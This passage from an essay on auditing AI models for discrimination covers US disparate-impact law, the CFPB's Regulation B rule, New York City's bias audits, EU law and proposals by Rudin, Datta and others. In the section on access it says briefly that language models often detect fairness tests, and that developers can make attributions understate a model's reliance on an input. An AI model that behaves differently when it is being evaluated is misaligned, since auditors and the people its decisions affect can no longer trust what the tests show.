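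In employment, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991, as Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* recounts. A plaintiff must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even then, the plaintiff can win by identifying a less disparate alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

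In his 2025 order, President Trump said the doctrine creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ. His description leaves out the employer's chance to justify the practice. In *Trump's Executive Order*, the Leadership Conference, a coalition of civil-rights groups, accuses him of misunderstanding the law.

The order directed all federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority and to review pending cases that rely on disparate-impact liability. It also directed the Attorney General to determine whether federal law overrides state laws that impose such liability. But an executive order can't repeal a statute, so private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII.

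The change went further in credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds that now include race, religion, sex and age. Regulation B, which implements the Act, had recognised disparate impact since 1977 under the name "effects test". The official commentary gave the example of a minimum income for an overdraft. The rule might exclude more women and minority applicants, but a lender could probably keep it if income was demonstrably related to creditworthiness. The lender's income-only model would probably have been allowed for the same reason.

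The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the effects test from Regulation B in a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). Its main reason is the wording of ECOA. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under statutes that refer to the effects of an action, and the CFPB finds no such language in ECOA. In a 1976 report, a Senate committee cited *Griggs* and said that courts could look at effects, but the CFPB gives the report less weight than the Act's wording. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims.

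The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, and most commenters opposed the rule. Many argued that the effects test matters more as lenders adopt complex AI systems. The agency replied to such objections that "policy cannot override the law". GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, notes that the CFPB had no data to quantify the expected savings for lenders. The CFPB also acknowledged that some consumers may face greater barriers to credit.

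For an auditor, the most important part of the change to Regulation B may be its treatment of proxies. NCLC, a consumer group that opposes the change, writes in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that a neutral criterion now violates the regulation only if it acts as a proxy and the lender designed or applied it with intent to discriminate. If the lender deletes A and least squares moves the weight to the postcode without anyone noticing, an auditor could measure that shift exactly and still have no evidence of a violation. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the agency's supervisors now look for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

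Lenders may still monitor outcomes by group and use proxy analysis to check their own results, as Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* explains. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* notes that disparate-impact claims also remain available under the Fair Housing Act and some state laws. A mortgage lender could therefore have to justify using a postcode that a credit-card company could use without explanation.

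The new rule has been in force since July 21, 2026, but lawsuits could still overturn it. The National Fair Housing Alliance and its co-plaintiffs are challenging it in Washington, though they didn't ask the court to suspend it in the meantime. The CFPB asked the judge in November to uphold the rule (Perera, 2026, *CFPB Says Anti-Bias Rule Rollback Tracks Fair Lending Law*), and the two sides will submit written arguments until January 12, 2027 (Mondaq, *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*). On October 29, Rouzer (2026) announced a second lawsuit, in Massachusetts, in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

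ECOA protects anyone who follows the agency's official rules in good faith, even if a court later strikes those rules down. National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor* argues that if a court restored the effects test, this protection could limit lenders' liability under the test to future conduct, although it is unclear what good faith would require.

### New York City's impact ratios

New York City's Local Law 144 takes the opposite approach to the new credit rule, requiring evidence about outcomes but not about intent. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, explains that employers may not use an automated hiring tool in the city without a bias audit and the required notices.

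The audit centres on the impact ratio. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), the auditor calculates the share of each racial or ethnic group and each sex that the tool selects, then divides each share by the highest one. Federal employment guidelines use a similar ratio and generally treat a value below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool.

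Suppose an employer used the lender's models to select job candidates. The table compares the impact ratio for the less favoured group with the result of a swap test. The cutoff is 0.8 for the first three models and 0.6 for the income-only model. In one group, 70% have high incomes, compared with 50% in the other.

| Model | Decisions that change when A changes | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 50% | 0 |
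| Proxy | 0 | 0.11 |
| Combination | 50% | 1 |
| Income only | 0 | 0.71 |

The combination model gets a perfect ratio even though half its decisions depend on A. The income-only model uses neither A nor the postcode, but its ratio is below 0.8. An employer might be able to justify that ratio, but the city's audit has no stage for doing so.

The rules also limit which data auditors can use. Cen and Alur explain that auditors must use records of real applicants if there are enough, and may create test cases only if there are not. Auditors could add a swap test, but the rules don't require one. Auditors can't infer a missing race or sex, so the comparison leaves out applicants who didn't state theirs. The rules don't specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring process.

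DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 New York's State Comptroller called enforcement of the law, Local Law 144, "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. The city agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

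### European law

European Union law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral criterion puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. The defendant can justify the criterion by showing that it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The claimant does not have to prove intent, and once they establish facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant has to prove that there was none.

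The EU's Court of Justice has also treated secrecy as a reason to shift the burden of proof. In its 1989 *Danfoss* judgment, the court held that if employees couldn't understand a pay system, and women's average pay was lower across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the system didn't discriminate. A judge could plausibly apply the same reasoning to a secret scoring model, though *Danfoss* was about wages and predates such models.

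The EU's AI Act requires some developers to prepare evidence about their systems, but it doesn't set a new test for discrimination, such as a required impact ratio or a maximum flip rate. It classes most systems that score people's credit or screen job applicants as high-risk. Developers of these systems must examine their training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, keep technical documentation and assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. They generally carry out that assessment themselves.

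These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's report *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply to systems such as credit scoring from December 2, 2027, and to AI built into regulated products from August 2, 2028. The older law on indirect discrimination applies in the meantime.

### Requiring the information to be absent

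None of these laws requires a developer to show that a model contains no information about A. The argument for such a requirement is precautionary:

1. A model can base its decisions on A only if it has information about A.
2. Auditors can't always tell whether a model uses the information it has.
3. When a violation could do serious harm, developers shouldn't leave in place a means of committing it that auditors can't rule out.
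4. So the developer should have to show that nobody can recover A from the model.

Few researchers make this demand outright. Gichoya and colleagues raised the concern behind it when they described networks' ability to recognise race in X-rays as a risk for medical use. Erasure methods such as LEACE are some of the tools a developer would need.

The requirement would rule out acceptable models. A probe can predict race from the activations of a classifier trained on everyday photographs, so almost any image network would fail. The lender's income-only model would also fail. If 70% of one group and 50% of the other have high incomes, the score alone predicts A with an AUC of 0.6. To pass, the lender would have to drop income and give everyone the same score, which would raise the expected loss by 20%, from 0.192 to 0.230.

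A model that breaks the rule, such as the lender's combination network, could also meet the requirement if the auditor checked only the last hidden layer. If she instead checked all the inputs together, hardly any model would meet it.

A defender of the requirement could limit it to cues that a developer can remove without losing anything useful. For example, a hospital can crop a metal token out of its scans before training, which is easier than proving that the network ignores the token. The case for the requirement is also stronger when the inference itself does the harm. A customer may object to a shop working out that she is pregnant, even if the shop does nothing with the conclusion. But for a rule about decisions, the second premise is a better reason to improve tests of whether a model uses information than to ban the information.

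### Locating a proxy and then judging it

Datta and colleagues want evidence about the steps inside the model, followed by a human judgment:

1. A model that targets A and a model that doesn't can give the same results in swap tests and group comparisons.
2. What the rule should forbid is proxy use, where a step in the model both predicts A and influences the output.
3. Some proxy uses have a good justification, and neither the model nor the data can show which ones do.
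4. So the auditor should locate each proxy use, and a person should decide whether it is acceptable.

They deliberately keep the two tasks separate. A program can answer the factual question of whether short study time predicts both alcohol use and poor grades. Whether a school may act on that relationship is what they call a normative judgment, and a school, a court and a parent might disagree about it.

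Disparate-impact law has a similar division, since a plaintiff identifies a practice and the employer then justifies it. But a legal case normally starts with a gap in outcomes between groups, while Datta and colleagues' method can find a masked proxy that produces no such gap. The method also differs from the CFPB's new rule because it flags a proxy whether or not anyone intended it.

The main difficulty is finding the proxy, because the method needs the program's code and becomes impractical for deep neural networks. A developer could also rewrite the program in a way that changes the method's result but none of the program's decisions.

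Datta and colleagues accept this drawback to look beyond inputs and outputs, and they assume an honest developer. Their method is therefore well suited to a lender checking its own decision tree, but much less so to a regulator investigating a hostile company. The regulator could still use a gap or a changed decision to choose which parts of a model to examine.

### Requiring a model that people can read

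Cynthia Rudin, who worked on the COMPAS study with Fisher and Dominici, objects to relying on tests after training. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that developers should use models people can understand. Combined with the limits of testing, her argument is roughly this:

1. Nobody can test a complex model on every input, and explanations added after training can misdescribe it.
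2. In courts, hospitals and banks, an unnoticed error can do someone serious harm.
3. For many of these decisions, a readable model predicts about as well as a complex one.
4. So these institutions should use a readable model where one performs as well.

Rudin argues that if an explanation matched a complex model perfectly, it would be an equivalent model, and nobody would need the complex one. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about the other 10%, and the reader may not know which cases those are.

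Her best-known example is a short list of rules that was about as accurate as COMPAS on the Florida records. It predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. A reader can see that the list uses sex as an input but not race.

The rules don't show how closely prior offences are associated with race. Likewise, the formula of the lender's proxy model looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how closely the postcode matches A. Reading a model can replace a swap test, but not a search for proxies, which needs data about people. Large models are also harder to read. Few people could say what a decision tree with 1,030 nodes does as a whole, though anyone can follow a single path through it.

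Rudin could reply that a readable model makes the remaining work much easier. The auditor knows which inputs to compare with A, and if the postcode looks suspicious, the developer can remove it and measure the change in accuracy. Xin and colleagues' list of good decision trees strengthens this reply. If a trillion trees predict almost equally well, and some of them don't rely on A, a court would need a good reason to choose one that does.

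The third premise is the most open to dispute. It is plausible for tables with a few dozen meaningful columns, like the COMPAS records, but much harder to defend for X-rays and free text, where the inputs are pixels and words and the best models are large networks.

A developer can guarantee that a model ignores some inputs without making the whole network readable. If a program deletes names from résumés before they reach a language model, changing the name can't change the answer, and the developer doesn't need to run thousands of queries to establish this. The guarantee covers only what the program deletes, so a school or club listed on the résumé may still suggest the applicant's race.

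### How access limits proof

A developer who controls access to a model also controls which of these arguments an outsider can test. Companies have some legitimate reasons to restrict access, including trade secrets, personal data and security. Cen and Alur think the ability to query the model is the best minimum level of access, partly because queries reveal little sensitive information. Queries also let an auditor test situations that haven't arisen yet and use the same procedure after the developer changes the model's design.

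Cen and Alur add that this kind of test works better on software than on people. If an auditor asked a company's recruiters to assess fictitious applications, the recruiters would know about the test and could hide their preferences. A fixed model gives the same answers in a test as in normal use. This is less certain for language models, which often detect fairness tests.

Querying a model reveals little about its developers' intentions or working practices, as Cen and Alur acknowledge. Around 2017, one objective in Facebook's system for ranking posts gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor with access to the training procedure could have asked about that weight much earlier. If a legal standard requires intent, documents about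 the training procedure may be the only useful evidence.

Casper and colleagues want auditors to have access to the model's internals and the developer's records. They argue that technical, physical and legal safeguards can keep the security risks of this access small. They also want auditors to disclose what access they had, because a finding of no reliance is weaker evidence if the auditor only ran a thousand queries than if they also inspected the code.

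Cen and Alur's caution seems reasonable for a law that concerns only outcomes, such as Local Law 144. For a claim that a large model doesn't use a proxy, Casper and colleagues have the better argument, because queries give the least coverage of the models that most need inspection. An auditor can't safely rely on the developer's own evidence instead, because developers can make attributions understate a model's reliance on an input. The auditor should check any attributions the developer supplies against the model itself.

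The EU's AI Act falls between these positions. Regulators can demand the source code of a high-risk system, but only if they need it to assess compliance, and only after testing based on the developer's data and documents has proved insufficient.

Individuals have much less access to evidence than regulators do. In its *Meister* judgment of 2012, the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected job applicant who suspected discrimination had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else. But it added that a national court could count the employer's refusal to disclose any information as one of the facts that suggest discrimination.
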